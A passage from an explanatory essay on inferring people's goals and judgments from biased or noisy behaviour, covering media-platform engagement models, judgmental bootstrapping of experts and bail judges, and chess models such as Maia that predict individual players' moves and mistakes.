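The advantage depends on modelling the bias correctly. When Chan and colleagues treated people with systematic biases as merely noisy, the inferred goals were sometimes less accurate than the observer's initial guess. For example, a short-sighted person may head for a small reward nearby because they don't see the large one further away, and the observer then concludes that the large one can't be worth much more. Assuming the right type of bias was often enough, even if the assumed strength was wrong.

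These people were also simulated. Chan and colleagues explain that this was necessary because checking an inferred goal requires knowing the real one, and asking people what they want only works if their answers are unbiased.

### Evidence other than choices

Still, what people say is the most obvious place to look. If Nora says on most Monday afternoons that she regrets the cake, this supports the temptation reading only if the modeller assumes that expressed regret usually reflects a person's goal. Expressing regret is also behaviour, so the three explanations that always fit can cover it too. Suppose the modeller assumes that people are four times as likely to express regret after a mistake as after a choice they really wanted. One expression of regret then multiplies the odds that the cake was a mistake by four. Nothing in Nora's behaviour can confirm the figure of four, and it probably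 varies with the company, since people may say things just to be polite, such as telling an aunt that they love the scarf she knitted.

The essay *Normative assumptions* proposes using people's other answers, their emotions and the stories they tell, as well as their regret. Each source needs its own assumption about when to trust it, but we can check the sources against one another. If Nora's Sunday orders, her regret and her answers to a friend all favor fruit, anyone defending the pressure reading has to explain why the same distortion affects all three.

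Another option is to intervene. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, consider an observer who sees which options a person tries but not how well they turn out. Suppose Sam is choosing between two cafés that serve a good meal 80% and 40% of the time. Sam experiences 10% of good meals as bad and 30% of bad meals as good, so the cafés seem to him to be good 78% and 54% of the time. An unbiased diner whose cafés really were good 78% and 54% of the time would follow the same pattern of visits. Biechy and colleagues prove that no number of visits lets the observer tell the two diners apart. (An observer who knew how good the meals really were could do better.)

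They also prove that an observer can detect confirmation bias by intervening to make a person's favourite option fail many times in a row. In their model, a person with this bias discounts a bad result more heavily the more they expected a good one. An unbiased person gives up on the option, while a person with a strong enough bias keeps coming back. But the test can't detect every bias. If Sam overlooked some good meals but always recognised a bad one, he would respond to a run of bad meals exactly as an unbiased diner would. The test also only distinguishes between two explanations that the observer has specified in advance, so it could miss a third, such as someone returning to a bad café because they like the owner.

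### Impulse and deliberation on media platforms

Media platforms face the same problem, even though they have far more behavioural data than anyone will collect about Nora's dessert choices. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps and refills it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may have been hoping someone would take the bowl away. In their model, the platform's goal is to make its users happy, but it can observe only how much they consume.

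Each user has a deliberate side and an impulsive side. After each item, the deliberate side is still interested in another with probability q. While the interest lasts, each item is worth v, compared with w for doing something else. Once it ends, the user would like to leave. But after each item there is also a probability p that the impulsive side reaches for the next one before the deliberate side can act. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's moreishness. On average,

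items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − w)/(1 − q) − w × p/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the time when the user is interested, and the second covers the time when they are stuck. The user's deliberate side anticipates both periods and stays away if the net benefit would be negative.

Take two feeds where v is 3 and w is 1 (invented numbers):

| | Interesting feed | Tempting feed |
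| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of continued interest, q | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Moreishness, p | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Items the user wanted | 3 | 2 |
| Items the user viewed | 4 | 4 |
| Net benefit | 5 | 2 |

Swapping p and q does not change the distribution of session lengths, so even the lengths of a billion sessions would not show the platform which feed it was running. More data of this kind may even strengthen the wrong impression. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that the signals platforms collect in bulk, such as clicks and views, disproportionately reflect fast, emotional reactions.

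Experimenting with content can also mislead a platform. Suppose it starts with q at 1/2 and no moreishness, and gradually makes the content more tempting. The average session grows from two items to six, while the net benefit falls from 4 to 0. The platform sees steady improvement until p passes 0.8, when the user abruptly quits.

More tempting content isn't always worse, because it may also be more valuable. If v rises from 3 towards 5 as p rises from 0 towards 1, the net benefit climbs from 4 to a peak of 5 at p = 1/2, then declines. Engagement can mislead even when impulse plays no part, as when a long series of instructional videos replaces one short video that would have been enough.

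Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking a small sample of users how they feel about their sessions, and using the answers to decide how much to trust the engagement data. This would work well in the example, where the average net benefit after ten items is 12.8 on the interesting feed and 0.2 on the tempting one. The benefit keeps rising with session length on the interesting feed but peaks at four items on the tempting one.

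The survey helps only if users answer it from their deliberate side and that side's preferences are the ones that count. Kleinberg and colleagues say they treat the deliberate side's preferences as the person's actual preferences, which is a normative assumption. Someone who thought that people plan too strictly and enjoy themselves too little could look at the same sessions and treat the impulsive side's preferences as the actual ones.

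*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) extends the model to users who know that the algorithm is learning from them. For example, a listener may want calm music while working but get drawn into songs by a favourite singer. The listener's deliberate side decides whether to start listening, and the impulsive side decides how long to continue. If the singer's songs hold the listener for ten minutes and calm music for five, an algorithm that maximises listening time will play the singer unless the listener refuses those songs more than half the time. Each refusal gives up music the listener would have enjoyed, so refusing is worthwhile only for someone who looks far enough ahead.

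A listener who does this leaves a record that is harder to interpret, because some of the refusals are meant to steer the algorithm rather than to judge the song. Shirali shows that a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click on a button that does nothing else, lets users steer the algorithm without looking as far ahead. With this signal, users can register a considered objection no matter how long they keep listening on impulse.

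## When a smoothed model judges better than the person

Some judgments have an outcome that later shows whether they were right. A patient turns out to have the disease, a firm goes bankrupt, or a defendant fails to come back to court. The normative assumption is easy to accept here, because the person was trying to get the answer right. A modeller can therefore compare the person's accuracy with that of a smoothed model of the person. The model often wins, even if the modeller fitted it only to the person's own judgments and used no outcomes at all. Psychologists call this judgmental bootstrapping. (It has nothing to do with the statistical resampling method of the same name.)

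Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, imagines a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre who rates how likely each caller is to attempt suicide, using cues such as past attempts and access to a weapon. Suppose the ratings correlate .40 with actual attempts. Goldberg says it might be possible to raise this to .50 without collecting outcomes, because the psychologist gets bored, tired and distracted, and would rate the same caller differently on different days.

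Suppose, for example, that the psychologist has a steady policy that would produce ratings that correlate .50 with the outcomes, but random variation makes up 36% of the variance in the actual ratings. The policy accounts for the other 64%, so the actual ratings correlate √0.64, or .80, with the policy, and .80 × .50 = .40 with the outcomes. A model that recovered the policy exactly would produce ratings that correlate .50 with the outcomes.

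The modeller records the cues for a few hundred callers as numbers, along with the psychologist's ratings. A linear regression finds the weights that make a weighted sum of the cues match the ratings as closely as possible. Fitting many ratings at once averages out most of the random variation. The modeller then scores new callers with the weighted sum alone.

### The lens model equation

The regression also discards something useful if the psychologist's policy is more than a weighted sum. For example, the psychologist may rightly treat access to a weapon as more alarming in someone who has made an attempt before. The model judges better than the psychologist only if removing the noise improves accuracy more than losing such insights reduces it.

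The lens model equation separates the two effects. It requires two regressions on the same cues, one predicting the person's judgments and one predicting the outcomes. Each divides what it predicts into a fitted part, which is a weighted sum of the cues, and a leftover part. The equation uses five correlations:

- ra is the correlation between the person's judgments and the outcomes, which measures the person's accuracy.
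- Rs is the correlation between the person's judgments and their fitted part.
- Re is the correlation between the outcomes and their fitted part, so it shows how well any weighted sum of these cues could do.
- G is the correlation between the two fitted parts, and shows how closely the person's weights match the best ones.
- C is the correlation between the two leftover parts. It is positive if the person tends to be right when departing from their own formula.

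If we put every quantity on a scale with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then

judgment = Rs × fitted part + √(1 − Rs²) × leftover part

outcome = Re × fitted part + √(1 − Re²) × leftover part

On this scale, a correlation is the average product of two quantities. Multiplying the two lines gives four terms. Two of them pair a fitted part with a leftover part, and these average zero because a regression's leftovers are uncorrelated with every weighted sum of its cues. That leaves

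ra = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

The model of the person returns only the fitted part of the judgments. Setting Rs to 1 gives its accuracy, which is G × Re. Subtracting the person's accuracy gives Goldberg's condition:

gain = G × Re × (1 − Rs) − C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

The model beats the person when this is positive. The first term is the accuracy gained by applying the person's weights the same way every time, and the second is the accuracy lost by discarding the leftovers, the part of the person's judgments that the weights don't explain. If the leftovers are pure noise, C is zero, and the model beats anyone whose weights have some validity. If the weights have no validity, G is zero, and applying them consistently gains no accuracy.

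Rs, which psychologists often call the person's consistency, is different from retest agreement. Someone who followed a complicated rule perfectly would give the same answer every time and still have an Rs below 1. Researchers can only tell how much of the variation the model leaves unexplained is noise by having the person judge the same cases more than once.

### Goldberg's clinicians

Goldberg tested the idea on 861 psychiatric patients whom hospitals and clinics had diagnosed as clearly psychotic or clearly neurotic. Each had completed the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire that produces 11 scores. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had rated every patient from least to most psychotic using only those scores. Many clinicians believed that the scores had to be read as a pattern, which would put a weighted sum at a disadvantage.

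The typical clinician's ratings had a correlation of .28 with the diagnoses, compared with .31 for the typical model. The gain was small, but 25 of the 29 models were more accurate than the clinicians they modeled, and no clinician was ahead by more than about .01.

Goldberg also averaged the 29 ratings of each patient and modelled the average as if it came from one person. This time the model did slightly worse than what it was modelling. The published values show why:

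| | Typical clinician | Average of all 29 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| G | .68 | .72 |
| Re | .46 | .46 |
| Rs | .77 | .89 |
| C | .08 | .13 |
| Accuracy gained through consistency | .072 | .036 |
| Accuracy lost with the leftovers | .045 | .053 |
| Net gain from the formula | .027 | −.016 |
| Accuracy of the ratings | .28 | .35 |
| Accuracy of the model | .31 | .33 |

For the typical clinician, the first term is .68 × .46 × .23, or .072, and the second is .08 × .89 × .64, or .045. Averaging the ratings of all 29 clinicians cancelled most of their random errors, so a regression fitted to the average had half as much to gain. The part of the average that the regression left out contained less noise and a larger share of what the clinicians had correctly seen in the patterns, so discarding it lost more accuracy.

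The averaged ratings, at .35, also beat the typical model. Averaging several experts' judgments may therefore help more than modelling one expert, although every expert then has to judge every case. One expert could rate each case several times and average the results, but this would remove only that expert's own noise, not the quirks that differ between experts.

Goldberg fitted and scored these models on the same patients, which gave them an advantage, but they also did well on new patients. When he fitted each model to a seventh of the patients (123) and scored it on the rest, models won 79% of the comparisons. With a tenth of the patients (86), they won 72%. A small sample reduced the gain in a group of 200 patients from one clinic. All 29 models won when he fitted them to the whole group, but when he estimated their 11 weights from only 33 patients, they won 62% of the time and the average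 gain fell to .01.

In another group, of 181 patients, the clinicians clearly beat their models, .20 to .13. Their weights matched the best weights poorly (G was .24), but they tended to be right when they departed from their models (C was .19). Nobody could have known this in advance without the diagnoses.

### Random weights do about as well

A model of an expert may judge better than the expert only because any formula is perfectly consistent. Dawes points out in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that testing whether the model also benefits from the expert's knowledge requires comparing the expert's weights with weights from another source.

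With a colleague, Corrigan, Dawes generated 10,000 formulas for each of five tasks. They gave every cue the correct sign, such as a plus for good exam results, but chose the size of its weight at random. They also tried giving every cue the same weight, after putting the cues on a common scale. The table shows the average correlations with the outcomes:

| Task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
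| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Psychosis or neurosis | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 |
| Students' grades, judged in Illinois | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 |
| Students' grades, judged in Oregon | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 |
| Later ratings by faculty | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 |
| Values of ellipses in a laboratory task | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 |

Models of the judges beat the judges every time, but random weights roughly matched or beat the models in four of the five tasks, and equal weights beat them in all five. When cues are not negatively related to each other, changing their weights hardly changes the ranking that a weighted sum produces. The gain therefore came mostly from applying a sensible formula consistently, rather than from anything specific to the judge.

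Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, found the same in three datasets covering 847 candidates for management jobs. Psychologists had rated each candidate on seven qualities, such as leadership and communication, and then given an overall rating. In all three datasets, formulas that gave the seven ratings random positive weights reliably predicted supervisors' later ratings of job performance better than the psychologists' overall ratings. Yu and Kuncel also drew new random weights for every candidate, which removes all consistency. In two of the datasets, the psychologists were no more accurate than many of these simulated judges.

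The formulas still depended on the psychologists, who had supplied the seven ratings. Dawes argues that experts are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. In one study he cites, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded the features they saw, and rated the overall severity. The severity ratings didn't predict how long patients survived, but the recorded features did when a researcher fitted weights to the survival times.

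Judging more accurately than a person is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned that person's policy. A formula with equal weights might also be more accurate than the person, and all it contains about them is which cues they consider relevant and in which direction.

### Results from 52 tasks

Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, pooled 52 tasks from 35 studies, with 1,110 models of individual judges. On average, the model's correlation with the outcome was .07 higher than the judge's. They report a positive gain in 42 of the tasks, but their list of individual results shows 35 gains, 11 losses and six results that round to zero.

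The two largest gains, .73 and .67, both come from one study of eight students who predicted other people's scores on an attitude scale. Leaving these out would lower the average only to about .06, because the analysis gives more weight to tasks with more judges. The averages for different kinds of task were:

| Group | Tasks | Average gain | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert judges | 32 | .03 | −.07 to .10 |
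| Novice judges | 20 | .12 | .03 to .20 |
| Objective outcome | 33 | .08 | .01 to .14 |
| Test score as the outcome | 15 | .07 | −.08 to .21 |
| Someone's opinion as the outcome | 4 | .03 | −.19 to .25 |

The last row covers tasks in which another judge's opinion counted as the right answer. The gain was smaller there, but four tasks are too few to show that the difference is real. In one of them, 40 general practitioners decided whether to prescribe an antidepressant, and a guideline expert supplied the correct answers. The models did worse than the doctors by .05.

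The difference between experts and novices is also uncertain. Kaufmann and Wittmann repeated the analysis on 44 of the tasks, correcting for measurement error and similar problems. The average gain rose from .07 to .23, and experts now gained slightly more than novices. But the corrected figures are estimates of the gain with perfect measurements, so a hospital or bank that adopted such a model should expect a gain closer to the uncorrected figures.

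The models failed to outperform the people for various reasons. Clinicians who estimated people's IQ from inkblot tests beat their models by .14 and .17, though the regressions had to estimate ten weights from only 30 cases. In four weather forecasting tasks, the gain from using a model was zero. A model of the pathologists' severity ratings for Hodgkin's disease did no better than the pathologists, as expected if the ratings were unrelated to survival.

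A model that would otherwise beat the person can also lose if its formula is poorly built. In a study by Libby that Dawes describes, 43 bank loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers correctly classified 74% of the firms on average, compared with 72% for their models, and 77% of the officers beat their own model. But several of the financial ratios had a few extreme values. When Goldberg rescaled the ratios to reduce this problem, 72% of the models beat their officers.

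*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) helps explain when experts keep their advantage. This larger analysis covers 259 task settings, including laboratory experiments. Average accuracy was .55 for judges and .64 for their models. The models' advantage was smaller when judges had to find or assess the cues themselves instead of receiving them as numbers. C averaged .13 in those settings and .03 in the others, which suggests that the judges were using valid information the researchers had left out of the model. C was also higher for experts (.17) than for novices (.03).

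### The predicted bail judge

A bail judge sees the defendant in person, which gives the judge information that a model working only from the file doesn't have. Such private information is a common reason for keeping people in charge of decisions. Dobbie and Yang describe the hope that a person overseeing an algorithm will add information it lacks and correct its mistakes.

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues tested whether information outside the case files helped judges in New York City decide whom to release before trial. They trained a model to predict the judges' decisions from the case files. This "predicted judge" releases the defendants the real judges would be most likely to release, so it follows their usual policy without using anything they noticed only in the courtroom.

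Suppose there are 100 defendants with strong files and 100 with weak ones. Judges release 80 with strong files and 40 with weak files. Of those released, 10% of the strong group and 30% of the weak group miss their court date, for a total of 20 missed dates. A predicted judge that also releases 120 people would release all 100 with strong files and 20 with weak files.

If the judges' departures from their usual policy were noise, the defendants they jailed would have missed court dates at the same rate as released defendants with similar files. The predicted judge would then produce 10 + 6 = 16 missed dates, four fewer than the real judges. But if the judges had noticed real warning signs, and half of the jailed defendants with strong files and 60% of those with weak files would have missed their dates, the predicted judge would produce about 28. That is more than the real judges, so their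 exceptions would have been worth keeping.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues found that the predicted judge did better than the real ones. They conclude that "the costs of inconsistency outweigh the gains from private information" in this setting. This holds whether the judges were responding to their own mood or giving too much weight to something like the defendant's appearance, because in both cases their departures from their usual policy were on balance noise.

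Some judges may still have useful private information some of the time. A single predicted judge also represents all the judges, so it removes differences between them as well as each judge's own inconsistency. A model of one judge could remove only that judge's inconsistency. Nobody observes whether a jailed defendant would have come back to court, so any such comparison has to account for the missing outcomes.

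A later analysis of the New York data found errors that smoothing wouldn't remove. UChicago Crime Lab (2024) describes a test by the economist Ashesh Rambachan that checks whether accurate predictions of who will miss court could explain a judge's decisions, allowing for the judge's own aims and any information the judge may have that isn't in the file. If not, the judge is making systematic mistakes in prediction. According to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, Rambachan applied the test to 758,027 decisions and found that at least 32% of judges failed it. Because these mistakes depend on facts in the file, a model trained to predict the judges' decisions would tend to learn them too.

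### Errors that smoothing keeps

Goldberg quotes a 1965 warning by Cronbach and Gleser that if judges share a misconception about what a piece of information is worth, a model of their judgments will reproduce it.

Most of the evidence for bootstrapping uses correlations, which don't reveal errors that shift or stretch all the judgments. Suppose three programming tasks take 50, 80 and 120 hours, and a consultant estimates 35, 56 and 84. The estimates correlate perfectly with the true times, but are all 30% too low. A model of the consultant would also underestimate by 30%. Anyone who needs the number of hours, and not just a ranking of the tasks, should also check the average error against completed work.

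When a model learns from choices, smoothing can make a bias worse. Suppose a doctor picks the right treatment for a certain kind of patient 40% of the time and the same wrong one 60% of the time. A model that copied this inconsistency would be right in 40% of these cases, while one that smoothed it out by always giving the doctor's more common answer would never be right.

The method is attractive mainly because it needs no outcomes, but researchers need outcomes to show that it works. When they have them, a modeller can usually do better by fitting the outcomes directly. In Goldberg's data, a regression on the diagnoses reached .46, compared with .31 for the typical model of a clinician. Goldberg argues that it is reasonable to expect the model of a person to keep its advantage over that person where outcomes are unavailable. That is plausible for a suicide prevention centre, where outcomes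 exist but are hard to collect. The argument is harder to apply to the kidney choices because they have no outcome to check.

### Language models trained on experts

A language model trained to imitate an expert learns a probability for each answer the expert might give. If it samples its answers from those probabilities, it makes the expert's errors as often as the expert does. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves that such a model, trained on several experts, can't beat the best of them even with unlimited data. Its average score is the average of theirs, if each expert contributed equally.

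Lowering a model's temperature setting makes its answers less varied. Near zero, the model gives its most probable answer almost every time, which is a form of smoothing. Zhang and colleagues prove that this lets a model outperform a single expert whose only errors are random. Suppose an expert facing four possible answers picks at random 30% of the time and otherwise gives the right one. The expert is right 77.5% of the time, since a quarter of the random picks are correct. The right answer is still the expert's most common answer on every question, so a model that has learned the expert's probabilities exactly and always gives the most probable answer is right every time.

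Zhang and colleagues trained small language models on records of online chess games by many players, capping the players' ratings for each model. At a temperature near zero, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at around 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't surpass those players. They attribute this to a lack of diversity in the data, because the method works like a majority vote and needs players who make different mistakes.

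*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) states more generally that low temperatures help as long as the experts' errors are uncorrelated. A thousand chess players are more likely to meet this condition than one person, whose mistakes in similar cases often have the same cause. A direct test would be to train a language model on one expert's past judgments, lower its temperature, and compare its accuracy on new cases with the expert's. There seems to be no published experiment of this kind. The test would also need to include a formula with equal weights for comparison, since such a formula beat most of the human judges in the older studies.

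## Models built to reproduce a person's mistakes

A chess coach who wants to predict which mistakes a pupil will make next needs a copying model, which makes the same mistakes as the pupil, rather than a smoothed one. Chess suits this kind of model because strong programs can calculate how much a move harms a player's chances, so researchers can identify mistakes without relying on anyone's opinion. Some players have also played tens of thousands of games on Lichess, a free chess website that publishes its game records.

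### Predicting the human move

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, introduced Maia, a neural network modelled on AlphaZero. AlphaZero, a program from the company DeepMind, became superhuman by playing against itself and learning which moves win. Maia instead learned from people's games, and its task was to predict the move the person made, good or bad. The researchers trained nine versions, each on 12 million games between players in one 100-point band of ratings, from 1100 to 1900. (A player who outrates an opponent by 200 points should win about 75% of the time.)

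Limiting how far ahead a strong chess program looks, as chess websites do, is simpler than building a model like Maia, but the weakened program doesn't make the same mistakes as people. The researchers tested 15 weakened versions of Stockfish, a leading program, which predicted 33% to 41% of people's moves. All of them predicted strong players better than weak ones, and the strongest versions were the best predictors even of most weak players. The nine versions of Maia each peaked at about 51% to 53%, on players rated close to those they had learned from.

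Maia chooses a move without searching through possible replies. Adding a little search cut its accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points.

Newer models are more accurate. Maia-3, which Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) describe in *Chessformer*, predicts 57.1% of moves. Some of the improvement comes from information that earlier models lacked. *Otter* (Tarun Kumar S, 2026) started with a network that predicted 47.6% of moves when given only the board and the players' ratings. Adding the previous 20 moves raised this to 52.9%, and adding the clock raised it to 55.2%. Some of what looked like randomness in people's play was therefore a response to circumstances missing from the network's input.

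McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg count a move as a blunder if it lowers the player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. Maia predicted blunders more accurately than the AlphaZero-style programs did, although it predicted blunders less accurately than good moves.

### A separate version for each player

In *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2022) made personal versions of Maia for 400 players. They took the version trained on players rated 1900 and continued its training on 80% of one player's games. They then tested it on games they had held back, ignoring the first five moves by each side. The benefit depended on how many games the player had left:

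| Games by the player | Maia version nearest the player's rating | Personal version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 52.7% | 49.7% |
| 5,000 | 53.2% | 55.0% |
| 10,000 | 52.8% | 55.6% |
| 20,000 | 52.4% | 56.4% |
| 40,000 | 52.8% | 58.0% |

With only 1,000 games, personal training made the predictions worse, probably because the network learned accidents of those games.

The personal versions were more accurate on moves of every quality, including serious blunders. To find out how individual the blunders were, the researchers ran all 400 personal versions on 100 games by each player and noted which version predicted the most moves correctly. That version belonged to the right player 98.3% of the time, and 98.9% of the time when they used only blunders. A player's mistakes are therefore at least as distinctive as their play as a whole, so they can't be pure noise.

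The result is weaker evidence that the model can foresee a particular blunder. Suppose the right version predicts 55% of a player's moves and a wrong one predicts 50%. Over 3,000 moves, that is 1,650 correct predictions against 1,500. The gap is far too large to be chance, yet the right version still misses 45% of the moves. The definition of a blunder is also broad, covering roughly 35% of the moves in this data. Players also repeat their openings from memory. When the researchers ignored the first 15 moves by each side, identification accuracy from 100 games fell to 55%. The test on blunders seems to have included the openings, so habitual opening errors may explain part of the result.

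### Learning from twenty games

Fewer than 1% of Lichess players have played 5,000 games, which would take around 1,000 hours. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces Maia4All, which can adapt to a player from about 20 games. It builds on Maia-2, a single network that represents each rating band as a list of numbers and adjusts its predictions accordingly.

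The researchers first retrained the network on players with long records, whom they call prototypes, and gave each one a separate list of numbers. For each new player, a second network finds the prototypes whose moves are most similar to that player's and blends their lists. The researchers then adjust the blended list to fit the new player's moves, without changing the rest of the network.

With 20 games from a new player, Maia4All predicted 53.2% of the player's moves, compared with 51.4% for Maia-2. Using 500 games added less than half a percentage point. Adjusting the whole network instead of only the player's list raised accuracy slightly with 500 games but lowered it with 20.

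The gain is an average over all moves, so it doesn't show that 20 games are enough to learn a player's particular mistakes. The blend of prototypes may reproduce a weakness that the player shares with one of them, but the model has to learn any other weakness from the player's own few games, where it may have appeared only once or twice.

### The likeliest answer or a random draw

Maia and its successors give each legal move a probability. To produce a single move, the model can either always choose the most likely one, which smooths out inconsistency in the players' choices, or draw one at random according to the probabilities, which copies it. The same decision arises with any model that outputs probabilities, including language models used to simulate individuals.

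Suppose a player who reaches a type of position picks a sound move, A, 86% of the time and a blunder, B, 14% of the time. (People were about this steady on the divisive kidney choices.) A model that knows these probabilities and always predicts A will match the player's next choice 86% of the time. A model that instead picks A or B at random with the same probabilities will match only 76% of the time (0.86² + 0.14²), which is also how often the player would make the same choice twice. The second model blunders at the right rate but scores ten points lower than the one that never blunders. A modeller who selects models by accuracy will therefore prefer one that is steadier than the person.

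The effect is larger when there are more options. If a player chooses between three moves with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, always predicting the most likely move matches the player's choice 50% of the time, while drawing a move at random from those probabilities matches it only 38% of the time.

The accuracy figures for Maia and its successors are all based on each model's most likely move, so they show little about how often the models would blunder. Tarun Kumar S reports that Otter systematically underpredicts blunders, and explains that a model that predicts the most common move will underrepresent rare ones. The model's probabilities can still be accurate for rare moves, even though its single best guess leaves them out. If 70% of players find the safe move and 10% fall into each of three traps, the best guess is always the safe move, but a move sampled at random from accurate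 probabilities is a blunder 30% of the time. As described earlier, Zhang and colleagues used this difference to make chess models play better than the people whose games the models had learned from.

Even a model that draws moves at random from a player's exact probabilities reproduces only how often the player makes mistakes, not which positions they occur in. In 100 positions like the one above, the player and the model would each blunder about 14 times, but in the same position only about twice. A coach who wants to know where a pupil is likely to blunder should therefore look at the model's probabilities instead of a single simulated game.

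### Scoring the probabilities

A modeller can avoid rewarding excessive steadiness by scoring the probabilities a model assigns, not just its best guess. The usual score is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the person's actual choice, so lower is better. A model that assigned 99% to option A scores 0.01 if the person picks A, but 4.61 if the person picks B.

For the player who picks A 86% of the time, the average penalty for a model that gives A a probability of q is

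0.86 × (−ln q) + 0.14 × (−ln(1 − q))

Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.86/q = 0.14/(1 − q), so the best q is 0.86. Four models show the difference:

| Probability the model gives A | Accuracy of its likeliest answer | Average penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 86% | 0.48 |
| 86% | 86% | 0.40 |
| 95% | 86% | 0.46 |
| 99% | 86% | 0.65 |

All four models have the same accuracy, but the one that predicts the true probability gets the lowest penalty. Developers generally train these networks by minimising this penalty. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network, the network would learn the true probability of each of the person's choices, including blunders. In principle this holds even for rare blunders, although they take more data to estimate.

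The lowest possible penalty is 0.40 rather than zero because nobody can predict which of the player's choices will be blunders. A more erratic player would have a higher minimum, so the score is suitable for comparing models on the same person's choices, but not for deciding which of two people a model has learned better.

Researchers often convert the average penalty to perplexity by raising e to the power of that penalty. A perplexity of 4 equals the uncertainty of choosing among four equally likely moves. With 20 games per player, Maia4All's perplexity was 4.30, compared with 4.53 for Maia-2.

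Accuracy and average penalty can show quite different gains from personalizing a model. In *Matilda*, Carlson (2026) added a short description of each player's style to a model of people rated above 3000. Accuracy rose by only 0.2 percentage points, but the average penalty fell by 1.8%. For weaker players, Carlson found that adapting to a new person began to help after about 60 moves, or two games, although the gains were small.

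### Sixteen champions

Some models don't output probabilities that a modeller can score. Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026) faced this problem in *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* when they added search to personal models of 16 chess champions, including Bobby Fischer and Garry Kasparov. So they compared the overall pattern of each model's moves with the champion's.

To do this, they recorded the board before and after each move, used neural-network and statistical methods to compress each record to a point on a flat map, and divided the map into 225 cells. The pattern of play is the share of moves that fall in each cell. They compared patterns using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical patterns and 1 for patterns with no overlap. If P and Q are the two patterns and M is their average,

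divergence = ½ × Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ × Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

where the sums run over the cells. If the only two cells were moves A and B, a model that always played A would have a divergence of 0.07 from the player who picks A 86% of the time. A model that drew from the right probabilities would approach zero.

The averages for the 16 champions were:

| | Accuracy | Divergence from the champion |
| --- | --- | --- |
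| Maia-2 | 45.0% | 0.159 |
| Personal version | 45.5% | 0.141 |
| Personal version with search | 26.3% | 0.101 |
| The champion's own held-back games | – | 0.046 |

Search made the models much worse at predicting individual moves but brought their overall pattern of play closer to the champion's. Sogliuzzo and colleagues suggest that the search may favour moves typical of the player even when it misses the exact move. But they also warn that part of the improvement may come from smoothing by the search and by the compression of the boards, not from a better imitation of style. (Smoothing here means spreading moves more evenly over the map, which is different from applying a policy consistently.)

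The warning matters because a model can match an overall pattern while getting every case wrong. Suppose someone drinks coffee every morning and tea every afternoon. A model that predicts tea in the mornings and coffee in the afternoons has zero divergence but also zero accuracy. Including the board in each record reduces this problem, but many different positions and moves still share each of the 225 cells.

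The models also had an advantage because they chose moves in positions from the champion's own games, so half of each record, the board before the move, was right whatever the model did. The models with search differed from their champions by 0.101 on average, the same as the difference between the two most similar champions. Those two champions had reached their positions independently, though, so the models' result is less impressive than it looks.

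Two further comparisons would help. The first would run the search with another champion's personal version. If the divergence fell just as much, the improvement would have nothing to do with the individual. The second would draw moves at random according to the personal version's probabilities. Always choosing the likeliest move removes variety, and every model in the study played a single preferred move, so the study doesn't show whether search was needed to restore that variety.

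Search can improve accuracy. Carlson's model uses search results as evidence about which move a person will choose, but doesn't let the search make the choice. This raised accuracy from 60.1% to 66.1% for players rated above 3000 in fast games, but helped little for players rated between 2500 and 2800. The gain was largest where the most natural-looking move was a mistake and the player avoided it, so search seems to help mainly with predicting what strong players calculate correctly.

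### What reproduced mistakes are good for

McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues propose using personal models for coaching. A coach could look for blunders that a player's personal model gives a much higher probability than ordinary Maia does. If ordinary Maia gives a blunder 10% and the personal model gives it 50% (invented numbers), the player is likely to repeat it in similar positions, while most players of that strength avoid it, so it is a promising mistake to work on. The experiments measured how well the models predicted play, but did not test whether anyone improved after such coaching.

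A practice opponent should make mistakes at a realistic rate, so it shouldn't always play the most likely move. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) presents Allie, a model that imitates chess players at a chosen level of skill and also learns how long they think and when they resign. The researchers tested several versions in 7,483 games against 2,412 people on Lichess. The best version searched longer in positions where a person would think longer. Its strength differed from its opponents' by an average of 49 rating points, a gap at which the stronger side scores about 57%. A version that only drew moves from the learned probabilities matched its opponents' strength less closely.

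One possible reason is that small errors in the probabilities add up over a game. If a model gives a total probability of 1% at each move to terrible moves that the person would never play, drawing moves at random from the model's probabilities will produce at least one of them in about a third of 40-move games. A model used this way can therefore make more mistakes than the person, as well as different ones.

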